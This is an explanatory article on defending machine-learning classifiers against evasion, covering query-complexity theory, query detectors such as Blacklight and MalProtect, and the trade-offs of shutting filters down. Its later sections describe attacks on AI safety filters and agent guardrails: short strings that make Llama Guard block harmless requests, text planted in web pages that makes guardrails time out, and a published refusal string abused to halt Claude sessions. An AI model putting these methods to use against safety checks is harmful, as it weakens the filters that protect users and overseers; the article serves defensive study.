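# Passive and active defence of classifiers against adaptive evasion: going offline, retraining on attacks and patching blind spots

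## How do attackers find a classifier's blind spots, and what can a defender do about it?

In computer security, a classifier is a program that sorts incoming items into those to block and those to let through. Examples include spam filters, virus scanners, fraud detectors and the programs that screen dangerous requests to AI models. Most classifiers learn their decision rule from examples that people have labelled. Attackers study how the rule behaves and change what they send until it gets through. The operator can respond with passive defence, which means taking the classifier or the service behind it offline for a time without changing the rule, or with active defence, which means changing the rule so that it blocks the attacks found so far.

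A positive instance is an input that the classifier should block, such as a spam message, and a negative instance is one that it should let through. A false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier blocks, such as a job offer that ends up in the spam folder, and a false negative is a positive instance that it lets through. Operators can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold at which the classifier blocks, but this can greatly increase the other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. They set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set, though they thought that inconsistent labelling somewhat inflated this figure.

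A blind spot is a whole region of false negatives, or positive inputs that the classifier labels negative, rather than an isolated accident. Every known detection technique has blind spots, according to *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010). An evasive instance is an input that lies in a blind spot and serves the attacker's purpose. Evasion means altering a positive instance until it becomes an evasive one. The attacker does not alter the classifier itself, unlike in poisoning, where the attacker feeds the classifier inputs that damage it when it retrains on them.

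A spammer can look for a filter's blind spots without inside knowledge by opening an account with the same webmail provider as the intended victims, sending a message there, and checking whether it lands in the inbox or the spam folder. Each test message is a query that gives the spammer one label. If the filter blocks the message, the spammer changes something and tries again. Once a version reaches the inbox, the spammer sends it to everyone else. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that queries use up resources and arouse suspicion in large numbers, so attackers spread them over several accounts or slow them down. The filter's operator can use a query detector, which looks at sequences of queries for signs of an attacker's search and may raise the alarm before the search is over.

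### What an evasion costs the attacker

Getting some message past a spam filter is easy, since the spammer could send a recipe for soup. What matters is how much of the sales pitch survives. Lowd and Meek therefore gave the attacker a cost function, A(x), which measures how far an input x is from the one that the attacker would most like to send. Let the classifier work on D features, measurable properties of an input such as whether a certain word occurs in it. Write xᵢ for the value of feature i in the altered message, tᵢ for its value in the ideal message, and cᵢ for the price of changing that feature by one unit. The cost is then

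A(x) = c₁|x₁ − t₁| + c₂|x₂ − t₂| + … + c_D|x_D − t_D|

This is a weighted ℓ1 cost. If every weight is 1 and every feature is a word, A(x) is the number of words the spammer has added, removed or disguised. Unequal weights reflect that deleting the product's name hurts a spammer more than deleting "the".

The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier f, written MAC(f, A), is the lowest A(x) among all inputs that f labels negative. (Strictly it is the greatest lower bound, since the lowest value may lie exactly on the classifier's boundary.) An attacker rarely needs the very cheapest evasion, so the theory asks for a near-minimal one, an input that f labels negative and for which

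A(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · MAC(f, A)

If the smallest successful evasion changes 20 words and ε is 0.1, any version that gets through with 22 or fewer changes is good enough for the attacker. The defender can hope that MAC(f, A) is high, so that even the best evasion spoils the message, or that finding a near-minimal evasion takes too many queries.

### How many queries the search takes

The problem Lowd and Meek posed concerns the second hope. An attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, may query any other input, and wants a near-minimal evasive instance. The question is whether the number of queries needed grows polynomially with the number of features D, like D or D², or exponentially, like 2 to the power D, so that each extra feature doubles the number.

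Lowd and Meek answered this question for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for every feature present and block the input when the sum passes a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. A polynomial number of queries brings the attacker within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum when features take continuous values, and within a factor of 2 when each feature is either present or absent and all changes count equally. The second result is more surprising, because Lowd and Meek also proved that determining whether a given feature influences such a classifier is NP-complete, so no efficient general method for it is known. An attacker can therefore get close to the minimum without working out which features influence the filter.

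Lowd and Meek tested this in simulation on the two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each pairing of a filter with a list of words the attacker could change. In 16.3% of the runs against the first filter and 27.6% against the second, the search could not find even one influential feature to start from. When it did find one, it typically ended within 17% of the minimal cost, and in the worst run it ended 50% above it. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries against the first filter and 119,000 against the second, and the longest took nearly 6.5 million. A list of the 1,000 most common words cut the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. A provider that monitors its accounts at all should notice 10,000 test messages, but Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected someone who knows spam to need far fewer.

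Nelson and colleagues extended the theory from linear classifiers to the much larger family of classifiers for which either the positive set (all inputs labelled positive) or the negative set is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball is convex but a crescent is not. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts whatever falls inside a sphere around normal traffic also belongs to the family, because its negative set is a ball.

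If the classifier's positive set is convex, the attacker can infer the labels of some inputs without querying them. Suppose the attacker's cost is a weighted ℓ1 distance from the ideal message. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped body around that message, with 2D corners for D features, each of which changes one feature up or down. If the classifier labels every corner positive, everything between the corners is positive too, and no evasion costs C or less. If it labels any corner negative, the attacker has an evasive instance at cost C. At most 2D queries therefore show whether the minimal cost exceeds C, and the attacker can narrow down the minimal cost by binary search.

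A worked case gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose that the attacker knows at the start that the cheapest evasion costs between 1 and 16 units, so that the ratio G between the upper and lower bounds is 16. Each step of the search tests the geometric mean of the two bounds, which replaces the ratio by its square root: from 16 to 4, then 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09. With ε = 0.1 the search may stop once the ratio is no more than 1.1, which happens at the fifth step. The general formula is

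L = ⌈log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε))⌉ = ⌈log₂(4 / 0.1375)⌉ = ⌈4.86⌉ = 5

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nelson and colleagues devised a version of the search that follows one direction for several steps before checking the others, and proved that it never needs more than

L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) · 2D

queries. For 100 features this comes to 5 + 7 · 200 = 1,405. (With so few steps the plain search actually has the lower ceiling, 5 · 200 = 1,000. The refined version pulls ahead from L = 8 onwards.) They also proved that in the worst case no method can manage with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, here 100, so there is not a great deal left to gain.

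Other cases are harder for the attacker. When it is the negative set that is convex, the best method that Nelson and colleagues offer relies on random sampling and needs a number of queries that grows roughly as D⁵. That is polynomial, and so "efficient" in the theorist's sense, but 100⁵ is ten billion. And if the attacker measures cost as straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes (an ℓ2 cost), a convex positive set becomes practically unsearchable. The diamond turns into a round ball with no corners, and pinning down a ball takes exponentially many points. The least number of queries that any method needs in the worst case is then

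((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)) to the power (D − 2)/2

With ε = 0.1 this is about 1,100 queries for 10 features, 7 million for 20, and 2 × 10³⁷ for 100. The family of classifiers is the same as in the 1,405-query case, and only the attacker's cost function has changed. These high counts offer a defender limited reassurance, because real attackers seldom need to be near the optimum. Nelson (2010) observes in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, that any evasion below the attacker's maximum acceptable cost will serve.

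### What the theorems assume

All these results assume a classifier that does not change while the attacker probes it. The binary search depends on this because each step relies on bounds found in earlier steps. Nelson and colleagues state the assumption and leave open whether the search can succeed against a learner that adapts as it is queried. Five years earlier, Lowd and Meek had ended by asking whether anything an attacker learns about a spam filter would still help once the provider has retrained it.

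The theory makes other idealised assumptions, some of which make evasion look easier than it is. It assumes the attacker can query any combination of feature values, but a spammer has to write an actual email, and, as Nelson notes, no email contains a word 1.7 times. The searches are also conspicuous because the queries cluster around the message the attacker wants to send.

Support vector machines with curved boundaries and neural networks mostly fall outside the convex family, but attackers evade them too. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, showed in experiments that an attacker can train a stand-in classifier on similar data, find an evasion that works against it, and reliably use that evasion on the real target. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, consider attacks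 that use only the classifier's final label to be the most relevant threat to deployed systems, and report that with enough queries such attacks can do as well as ones with full access to the model. The query counts above are exact for the cases they cover, but an operator can't use them to work out how much probing a particular filter will withstand.

### Going offline, retraining and patching in advance

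Attackers find blind spots by seeing how the classifier responds to test messages, so the simplest defence is to stop responding, which is called passive defence. A webmail provider that notices a long run of nearly identical test messages could shut down the filter, or the whole service, for a day. The attacker learns nothing new during the shutdown, but the decision rule is the same when the service comes back, so everything learned earlier still applies. A spammer interrupted after the third step of the worked example still needs two more steps, and an evasive message found before the shutdown works just as well after it. The effect of a shutdown also depends on whether the system is fail-open, meaning everything passes while the classifier is off, or fail-closed, meaning nothing does. The nearest thing to passive defence in the research literature is a fail-closed arrangement suggested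 in *When Not to Classify* (2017), a paper on detecting attacks on neural networks. Once the operator detects an attack, a machine that obeys voice commands could go into a "sleep" mode in which it can do no damage.

In active defence, the operator labels the discovered evasive instances as positive and retrains the classifier on them. If the new decision rule blocks these attacks as well as everything the old one blocked, fewer inputs get through, so MAC(f, A) cannot fall. The attacker still knows which region is blocked, but the evasive instance no longer works, so they must search again further out. In practice, retraining to cover one region may open a gap in another, and the classifier may also start to block legitimate inputs that resemble the attacks. In tests on classifiers that censor network traffic, *NetGuise* (2026) found that each round of retraining on disguised traffic recovered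 less performance than the one before, and that covering the remaining disguises required a tighter boundary, which increased the risk of false positives.

A defender who retrains on discovered attacks is always at least one attack behind. With advance patching, the defender tries to remove that delay by predicting which evasions an attacker would choose and changing the decision rule to catch them before anyone has used them. This requires a model of the attacker, including a guess at the cost function A, as in the game-theoretic model that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004. Nelson's thesis warns about this guess, because an attacker's real cost function is hard to specify and a rule built around the wrong one may acquire new blind spots.

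### Competing names for these defences

"Passive" and "active" are not settled terms for going offline and retraining. Nelson's thesis closes with a long discussion of open problems in evasion and possible defences. The thesis considers whether a defender could mislead an attacker by answering suspected queries falsely and, separately, what would happen if a classifier retrained on the queries it received. It does not contrast passive and active defences, and none of the other works named so far uses those words to draw the distinction.

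Worse, some researchers, such as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, already use "active defence" to mean controlling a system's responses while an attack is under way, by rejecting suspicious queries or misdirecting whoever sent them. *MalProtect* (2023), a query detector for malware classifiers, is an example. When it detects probing, it can return inconsistent labels, ban the account, refuse further queries or alert an administrator. The version its designers tested labels every suspicious query as malware, so the attacker keeps failing without necessarily knowing that a detector is there. "Rejecting or misdirecting queries" is a clearer name for this kind of defence, which is neither active in the sense of retraining, since the underlying decision rule never changes, nor passive, since the service keeps answering.

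The two kinds of response can work together. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a deployed model cannot redraw its boundary during an attack, so something else has to hold off the attacker. They call such defences necessary but insufficient, because in their experiments on image classifiers, attackers who adapted to the rejections eventually got round them. Nelson points out another drawback, which is that ordinary users get false answers if the detector mistakes them for attackers.

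Biggio and colleagues draw a better-established distinction between reactive and proactive defence. In their reactive arms race, the attacker studies the classifier and alters the attack, for instance by misspelling a word that the filter associates with spam. The designer then examines the new samples and retrains the classifier or adds features to it, and the cycle starts again. In the proactive version, the designer models an attacker, simulates the attacks and builds in countermeasures, repeating these steps before the classifier goes into use. They prefer the proactive approach, arguing that it makes each new vulnerability harder to find, but acknowledge that it cannot account for what the designer fails to foresee.

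Retraining on discovered attacks is reactive in this sense, and patching blind spots in advance is proactive. Going offline is also a reaction, but it is not part of the cycle that Biggio and colleagues describe, in which the designer always responds by changing the classifier. A later survey, *Wild Patterns* (2017), also omits it, listing the reactive measures as prompt detection of new attacks, frequent retraining and expert checks on the classifier's decisions.

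Sources also define "proactive" differently. For Biggio and colleagues, a defence is proactive if the defender moves first. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, uses "proactive" only for a defence that the operator mounts without specific knowledge of the attacker's strategy, aims or information. A spam filter patched in advance against the expected next trick of one well-studied gang would be proactive by Biggio and colleagues' definition but not by the review's.

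## When does going offline stop an attacker?

Passive defence begins with an alarm, which may come from a counter of failed logins, a query detector or an administrator who reads the logs. The operator can then cut off one account, switch off one feature (such as the page where users upload files for scanning) or shut the classifier down for everyone. Service resumes after an hour, a day or a manual review.

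Since the decision rule has not changed, all the operator has gained is time. Suppose that a search needs Q queries, that the alarm goes off after every q queries, and that each shutdown lasts for a time T. The attacker then probes in ⌈Q/q⌉ rounds and spends a total of

(⌈Q/q⌉ − 1) · T

waiting between them. The search described earlier for a classifier with 100 features needs at most 1,405 queries. If the alarm goes off after every 51 queries and each shutdown lasts a day, the attacker needs 28 rounds and waits 27 days. If the alarm takes 1,500 queries to go off, the search ends first and the shutdown delays nothing.

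The delay is therefore long only if the search is long and the alarm comes early. The length of the search depends partly on how small the attacker needs the change to be. Against a convex positive set with 100 features, an attacker who measures change by straight-line distance has no practical way to get within 10% of the minimum. But Nelson and colleagues also proved that an attacker who accepts slightly more than √D times the minimum, here ten times, can use the same quick search as in the 1,405-query case. Malware writers may need even fewer queries. In the tests reported in *MalProtect*, 100 or fewer were usually enough to disguise a malicious program from an undefended classifier, because each change adds or removes a whole feature, whereas an attack on an image classifier slightly alters the colours of pixels.

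Identities also have to be hard to replace, since shutting down one account won't stop an attacker who can open another in a minute. And the outage has to deny attackers what they want. It does so if they are trying to get past the classifier, but attackers who want the service to fail may trigger a shutdown on purpose.

### Login lockout

Locks are where passive defence works best. A fingerprint or face reader is a classifier whose positive instances are impostors, and its false-accept rate is the chance that it admits an impostor on a single try. If that rate is p, the tries are independent and the lock shuts after n failures, an impostor gets in with probability

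1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to n · p when p is small. Take, purely for illustration, a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000 and five tries. The chance is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 1 in 2,000. Without a lockout, an impostor would have an even chance of getting in after about 6,900 tries, which at ten seconds each take 19 hours. With a day's lockout after every fifth failure, the same number of tries takes 3.8 years. And if the lock demands the owner's passcode after the fifth failure, the impostor's chance with a finger or a face stays at 1 in 2,000.

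A four-digit PIN gives the same odds for the first five guesses, provided the owner picked it at random. But with a PIN, the impostor can rule out each wrong guess, and it stays ruled out after a day's lockout. At five guesses a day, the impostor will find the right one of the 10,000 PINs within five and a half years, and much sooner if the owner chose a common one such as 1234.

These figures apply to an attack on one particular owner. An attacker who doesn't mind whose account opens can make five tries on each of 1,000 accounts, which gives a 39% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of getting into at least one. The formula also assumes that the fifth try is no more likely to succeed than the first. An impostor who searches, by improving a fake fingerprint after each failure, breaks that assumption, though five tries leave little room for a search. Counting failures also doesn't fix the lock's blind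 spot. A sibling whose face the reader confuses with the owner's gets in on the first try.

### How query detectors raise the alarm

Failed logins are easy to count, but the operator of a busy spam filter or image classifier has to pick out the inputs that belong to an attacker's search from the thousands it labels each day. Most research on query detectors concerns image classifiers, where evasion means altering a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

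*PRADA* (2018), an early detector, tries to detect people who query a model in order to copy it. For each client, it records the distance from every new query to the nearest earlier one with the same label. These distances form roughly a bell curve in ordinary traffic, but show spikes when a program spaces its queries deliberately. Once a client has more than 100 recorded distances, the detector tests whether they still fit the curve. It caught all the earlier copying attacks with no false alarms. But in *MalProtect*'s tests on malware, it raised so many false alarms that it seemed to be labelling most queries as malicious. *D-ADD* (2025) also found that it misses newer copying attacks, whose queries are spaced much like ordinary ones.

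In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector for evasion attacks. It stores each account's recent queries and uses a neural network to measure how similar two pictures look. It raises an alarm when a new query is too similar, on average, to the 50 stored queries most like it. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm, and had the operator cancel the account at each alarm.

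In tests against the detector, two standard attacks on a classifier of small photographs always succeeded eventually. The first took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, and the second took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both rates work out to one alarm for every 51 queries, so the detector raised the alarm almost as soon as it had its 50 pictures to compare. An attacker would have used up at least hundreds of accounts to get one altered picture past the classifier.

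Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector with queries disguised to look less alike. Their best version worked 76% of the time but still used up 97 accounts. They then calculated how an attacker could avoid every alarm with a single account. If the detector stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times 100 hours, more than a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker has to pay for enough extra queries to stay unnoticed, about $1,500 at Google's prices at the time, compared with $20 without the detector.

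A determined attacker may well have 97 accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with those of all users, so that switching accounts no longer helps. Comparing whole pictures would be far too slow, so it reduces each one to a fingerprint. It rounds off the pixel values, cuts the picture into short overlapping strips, converts each strip into a number with a one-way function and keeps 50 of the numbers. A small change to the picture affects few strips and leaves most of the fingerprint intact. If two pictures share more than 25 numbers, the detector flags the newer one as part of an attack. The function includes a secret value, so an attacker can't work out a picture's fingerprint in advance.

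Li and colleagues tried five attacks on four image classifiers, and the detector flagged every attack before it succeeded. For four of the attacks, the first alarm came after two to seven queries, and the detector flagged at least 95% of their queries. The fifth attack, which moves more slowly towards its goal, set off the first alarm after 19 to 48 queries, and the detector flagged between 62% and 95% of its queries. The false alarm rate stayed below 0.1%. When the operator refused to answer the flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

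They also tested Chen and colleagues' detector on the same small photographs. It too detected every attack in time, but it flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, and attackers who carried on succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. The detector clears its stored queries after each alarm and needs another 50 before it can raise the next, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. That rate would be enough if a ban ended the attack, but it is far too low if the attacker continues from a new account.

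Malware classifiers are harder to guard this way. When a search takes 100 queries or fewer, a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison can't raise an alarm until the search is at least half over. Similarity is also a weaker clue, because a malware writer can add many harmless features at once without breaking the program. *MalProtect* therefore combines six measurements, which cover the distance between queries, the features they share, the number of features in each and how unusual the combination is. A small model uses these measurements to detect whether an attack is under way. Like Li and colleagues' detector, *MalProtect* pools the queries of all users.

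In one set of tests, the attackers had the classifier's own training data. Without a query detector, they evaded the classifiers up to 84% of the time on one collection of Android apps and up to 94% on Windows programs. With *MalProtect*, they succeeded on average 13% and 5% of the time, and it raised the alarm after about six queries. On the Android apps, Chen and colleagues' method still let through 37.5% of attacks and *PRADA* 46.9%. *MalProtect* added few false positives to those of the classifiers. An attacker who knew exactly how it worked did not do significantly better, although its designers devised that attack themselves.

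### Bans, refusals and false answers

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query, an honest user who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. If the service responds to an alarm with a ban, it goes offline for that user permanently, and an honest customer loses their account over a single error.

Li and colleagues preferred to refuse only the flagged queries. An honest user then loses only one answer when a query is wrongly flagged, and the operator doesn't have to track down the attacker's other accounts. They point out that refusal works only if the detector catches most of an attack's queries, since the attacker makes progress with every query the detector misses. They also considered sending attackers misleading answers, but this takes more computing and record-keeping, and the operator has to make sure that no invented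 answer happens to be correct.

*MalProtect*'s constant "malware" answer is a simple way to mislead an attacker. It avoids the last problem because the attacker never gets the "harmless" answer they want. It also hides the alarm from attackers, but honest developers can't see it either.

Concealment matters because an attacker can learn from the defender's response. If a ban immediately follows a query, the attacker can tell that this query was too similar to the others, and can work out over many accounts how the detector behaves. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying bans so that they happen only at certain points in an account's history. In the version they worked out, the attacker gets at most 10% more queries from each account, which reduces the number of accounts their best attack needs from 97 to about 88, but each ban reveals less about its cause.

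All these responses are narrower than a full shutdown. If a service with millions of users went offline at every alarm, false alarms alone would keep it offline most of the time.

### Slow probing and attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues' detector deletes its stored fingerprints at regular intervals, for instance once a day, to save space. A patient attacker can stop at the first refusal, wait for the deletion and carry on. Li and colleagues tested this against the classifier of small photographs. Because the attacker loses only time, the experiment measures passive defence almost in isolation. All five attacks eventually succeeded. The fastest needed only 1,125 queries but had to wait for 1,092 deletions, which would take about three years at one a day. The slowest would have taken 180 years. The protection comes entirely from the length of the wait, so with hourly deletions the fastest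 attack would have finished in about six weeks.

Attacks that use fewer queries are harder to detect. To imitate more efficient future attacks, Li and colleagues removed queries from recorded attacks and checked whether the detector still caught them. With 50 queries left, it caught at least 89% of each kind of attack. With ten left, it still caught more than 90% of three kinds but only 48% and 31% of the other two. Attackers who accept more visible changes to the picture can also make their queries less alike. When Li and colleagues allowed changes four times as large, detection of two of the attacks fell to 40%. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared numbers to 15 brought detection of one back to 95% but didn't improve detection of the other, and it raised the false-alarm rate to 0.74%.

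These tests still left out attackers who study the detector's responses and adjust to them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that in 2023 other researchers got past Blacklight by using its refusals to adapt existing attacks. Hiding the refusals does not fully solve the problem, since Tsingenopoulos and colleagues got past the same detector without relying on them. Their own detector, which adjusts its behaviour as the attacker does, withstood the 2023 attack. The detection rates in the earlier papers are best read as results against attackers who had not yet adapted in this way.

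Newer designs look for other signs of a search, and none is clearly dominant. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) discusses a detector that flags runs of queries for which the classifier's two most likely labels are almost tied, since attackers tend to work close to the boundary between labels. By the time an attacker gets there, however, the search may be nearly finished. The same paper warns that detectors based on similarity may flag harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera. The 0.1% figures above don't reflect this problem, because they come from collections of unrelated pictures.

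### Attacks that need few queries or none

Every detector described so far works by detecting the attacker's search. An attacker who searches on a substitute classifier, as in Biggio and colleagues' experiments, hides the search from the operator, and the first query to the real target is the attack. Chen and colleagues say their detector can't catch this. When they tried it on their unprotected classifier, using a substitute trained on the same pictures, the classifier mislabelled 59% or 74% of the altered pictures, depending on the method, compared with 8% of unaltered ones. Attempts to force one particular wrong label worked 19% of the time.

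A few ordinary-looking queries can also help to train the substitute. In *PRADA*'s experiments on a traffic-sign classifier, the attacker sent 215 natural pictures, five for each of the 43 kinds of sign, and received only the labels. The pictures were varied, so a similarity detector would have very little evidence of an attack. The attacker then used the substitute to make altered pictures, and 91% of them also fooled the target. The attack worked less well on handwritten digits, where 20% of the altered pictures fooled the target after five queries per digit and 48% after 50. In the digit tests, each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range, so a person might well notice the alterations.

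Some attackers don't need a substitute either. If any mistake will do, they can send unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Chen and colleagues calculate that a classifier with 92% accuracy will make an error after about 13 pictures.

To defend against attacks prepared on a substitute, Chen and colleagues changed the classifier by training it in advance to correctly label altered pictures made with several other models. The share of altered pictures it mislabelled fell from 59% to 16% in one case and from 74% to 14% in the other. These rates were about the same as its error rate on unaltered pictures, but that rate had nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

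## Why is going offline useless against spam?

A phone that disables fingerprint unlocking for a day still opens with a passcode and keeps impostors out. A spam filter has no such fallback. Other people's servers keep sending mail while the filter is offline. If the system fails open, every message reaches the inbox. This is better for the spammer than evasion, because the original message gets through with its sales pitch intact. In the terms of the theory, the minimal adversarial cost falls to zero. If the system fails closed, it blocks wanted mail along with the spam.

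Many mail servers have a setting for what to do with mail when a filter fails. The mail server Postfix, for example, can pass messages to an outside filter called a milter. According to Postfix's *MILTER README*, if the milter fails, the server can accept mail "as if the filter does not exist", reject it permanently, accept it but freeze it in a queue, or refuse it with a temporary error so that the sending server tries again later. Postfix uses the temporary error by default. Danami's *Milter Settings* gives acceptance as the default, and Dr.Web's *Milter Section* gives rejection for messages that cause scanning errors.

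### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 legitimate messages, 4,000 ordinary spam messages and 100 evasive spam messages arrive every hour. The filter blocks 99% of the ordinary spam, none of the evasive spam and 0.5% of the legitimate mail. These volumes are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact size.

| State of the filter | Legitimate messages reaching inboxes per hour | Spam reaching inboxes per hour |
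|---|---|---|
| On, but evaded | 995 | 140 |
| Off, fail-open | 1,000 | 4,100 |
| Off, fail-closed | 0 | 0 |

Failing open saves five legitimate messages an hour but lets in 29 times as much spam. Interrupting a spammer's unfinished search for an evasive message doesn't help either, because the spammer can send the unaltered message during the shutdown. Suppose the search takes ten hours, after which the spammer sends 100 evasive messages an hour. Over 100 hours, that makes 9,000 messages. A 24-hour shutdown in the middle of the search leaves only 66 hours for evasive spam, or 6,600 messages, but the spammer can send 2,400 copies of the unaltered message during the shutdown, which brings the total back to 9,000. The shutdown also lets through an extra 95,040 messages from other spammers.

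Failing closed does stop the spammer, but it also disrupts legitimate mail. If the server discards everything that arrives during a 24-hour shutdown, users avoid 3,360 spam messages but lose 23,880 legitimate ones that would have reached them. If the server holds the mail and filters it afterwards, the 3,360 spam messages still get through because the decision rule hasn't changed, and both they and the legitimate messages arrive up to a day late.

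### When mail filters really failed

Two accidents show what each kind of failure is like in practice, although neither involved an attacker. On 24 January 2026, a temporary error in Gmail set off so many automatic retries that they overloaded its spam checks for almost five hours. According to Google (2026), Gmail kept delivering mail, usually no more than ten minutes late, and put a warning on messages it had not scanned. Google reported no lost messages, but the technology site TechSpot reported that users on Reddit and X said one-time login codes were expiring before they arrived.

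Microsoft's Exchange mail servers failed closed on 1 January 2022, when the malware scanner in two versions could not process the new year's date and crashed, leaving messages stuck in queues. According to the list of changes in Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022), the company first made the filter fail open by switching off malware scanning. It withdrew this workaround the same day, once it had a proper fix. One administrator commented that staff had come back from their holidays to find no mail since 1 January.

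### Two questions to ask before a shutdown

As with a spam filter, shutting down any other classifier makes sense only if the outage denies attackers what they want and legitimate users can wait. The table gives judgements about typical cases.

| Classifier | Does an outage deny attackers what they want? | Can legitimate users wait? | Is a full shutdown useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No if it fails open; if it fails closed, only until the held mail goes out | A few minutes for most mail, but not for login codes | No |
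| Malware scanner | No if files open unscanned; yes if new files stay locked | Often for a new program, rarely for a work document | Only for new programs |
| Card-fraud check | No if payments go through unchecked; yes if the bank declines them all | Not at a till | No, though blocking one card often is |
| Content moderation | No if posts appear unchecked; yes if they wait for review | Usually for a comment, not for a live broadcast | Sometimes |
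| Fingerprint or face login | Yes, because the lock stays shut | Yes, if they have a passcode | Yes |
| Safety filter for an AI model | No if the model keeps answering without it; yes if the model stops too | A casual user can, but a business that depends on the model may not | Sometimes, for one feature or a short time |

Failing open never passes the test, because removing a check lets through whatever it was blocking. A shutdown therefore has to fail closed, and the second question is whether users can tolerate that.

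Going offline can work when the place where attackers test is separate from the service that protects people. For example, if a malware scanner's maker runs a public page where anyone can upload a file and see the result, the maker can close the page while the scanner on customers' computers keeps working. This denies attackers the results and barely affects customers. A spam filter has no such separation, because the spammer tests it by sending mail to an ordinary mailbox.

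### Attackers who want the outage

Some attackers want the service to stop. For them, the answer to the first question is no, even if the system fails closed. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) distinguish attacks on a system's integrity, which get harmful inputs past the classifier, from attacks on its availability, which get harmless ones blocked. Their example of an availability attack is a dishonest merchant who wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders.

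An automatic shutdown makes such an attack easy. Suppose a mail provider switches off its filter for a day whenever a query detector raises the alarm, and the alarm takes 51 suspicious queries, as in Chen and colleagues' tests on pictures. Anyone who sends 51 suspicious messages a day can then keep the filter off indefinitely. If the filter fails open, a spammer has no reason to search for a blind spot, since 51 queries are far fewer than the 1,405 that the search in the earlier example might take. If it fails closed, a vandal or a business rival can cut off everybody's mail with the same number of messages.

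Victims may also switch off the filter themselves. In tests on the popular spam filter SpamBayes, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that an attacker who supplied 1% of its training messages could make it misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would be better off without it. They expected victims to disable the filter, or at least to search their spam folders for lost messages, and in both cases to see more spam.

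Since 2024, researchers have tried to provoke similar failures in the safety filters of AI models. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short texts that make a filter reject any harmless request they are added to. On Llama Guard 3, a filter whose inner workings are public, about 30 characters were enough to block more than 97% of legitimate requests. On GPT-4o, whose workings they could not inspect, the attack blocked less than 16%. Text prepared on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests on GPT-4o.

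The attacker in these experiments must first get the text into the victim's own requests, for instance by tampering with software on the victim's computer, and the victim can end the attack by finding and removing the text. The attack therefore cuts off one customer rather than the whole service. But if the provider suspends accounts after repeated alarms, the refused requests would get the victim banned. Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences on the filters. Both reduced the attack's success, but left the filters catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocking more than 10% of safe ones.

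A filter can cause an outage by answering very slowly, even if its answers are correct. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as shopping online. Before each action, a second model called a guardrail reasons about whether the action is safe. Text planted in a web page or document made guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as much reasoning text as usual across eight models.

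Zhou and colleagues then compared failing open with failing closed on a test shopping site. Without an attack, the agent completed five of ten tasks and each check took just over a second. The planted text raised the check time to 35 seconds. When the system failed open, allowing any action whose check lasted more than 30 seconds, the agent completed six tasks, but 17 checks timed out. In one checkout, the agent entered payment details and submitted the transaction without review. When the system failed closed, blocking any action whose check timed out, it stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed only three tasks.

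The difference between five and six tasks out of ten means little, but the unreviewed payment and the 34 blocked actions show the harm each setting can do. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever setting the defender picks. That holds when a single rule covers every action, but an operator could reduce both harms by letting the agent keep reading pages when a check runs out of time, while holding payments for a person to approve. Sharing a guardrail makes the problem worse. In another of their experiments, one agent's poisoned input kept a shared guardrail busy for more than 12 minutes, and the other agents each waited about two minutes.

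A stop switch can be a weakness even when its purpose is harmless. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes a string that Anthropic published so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal by Anthropic's model, Claude. Anyone who got that string into material Claude was reading could halt the session. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

### Partial measures that do work for mail

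Mail providers do refuse service for short periods, and sometimes it works. The best-known method is greylisting, in which a server answers an unfamiliar sender with a temporary error. A normal mail server tries again later and gets through. Much spam software doesn't retry, because moving on to the next address is quicker. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), an internet standard, recommends accepting retries made between one minute and 24 hours after the first attempt, then letting that sender's later mail through without delay.

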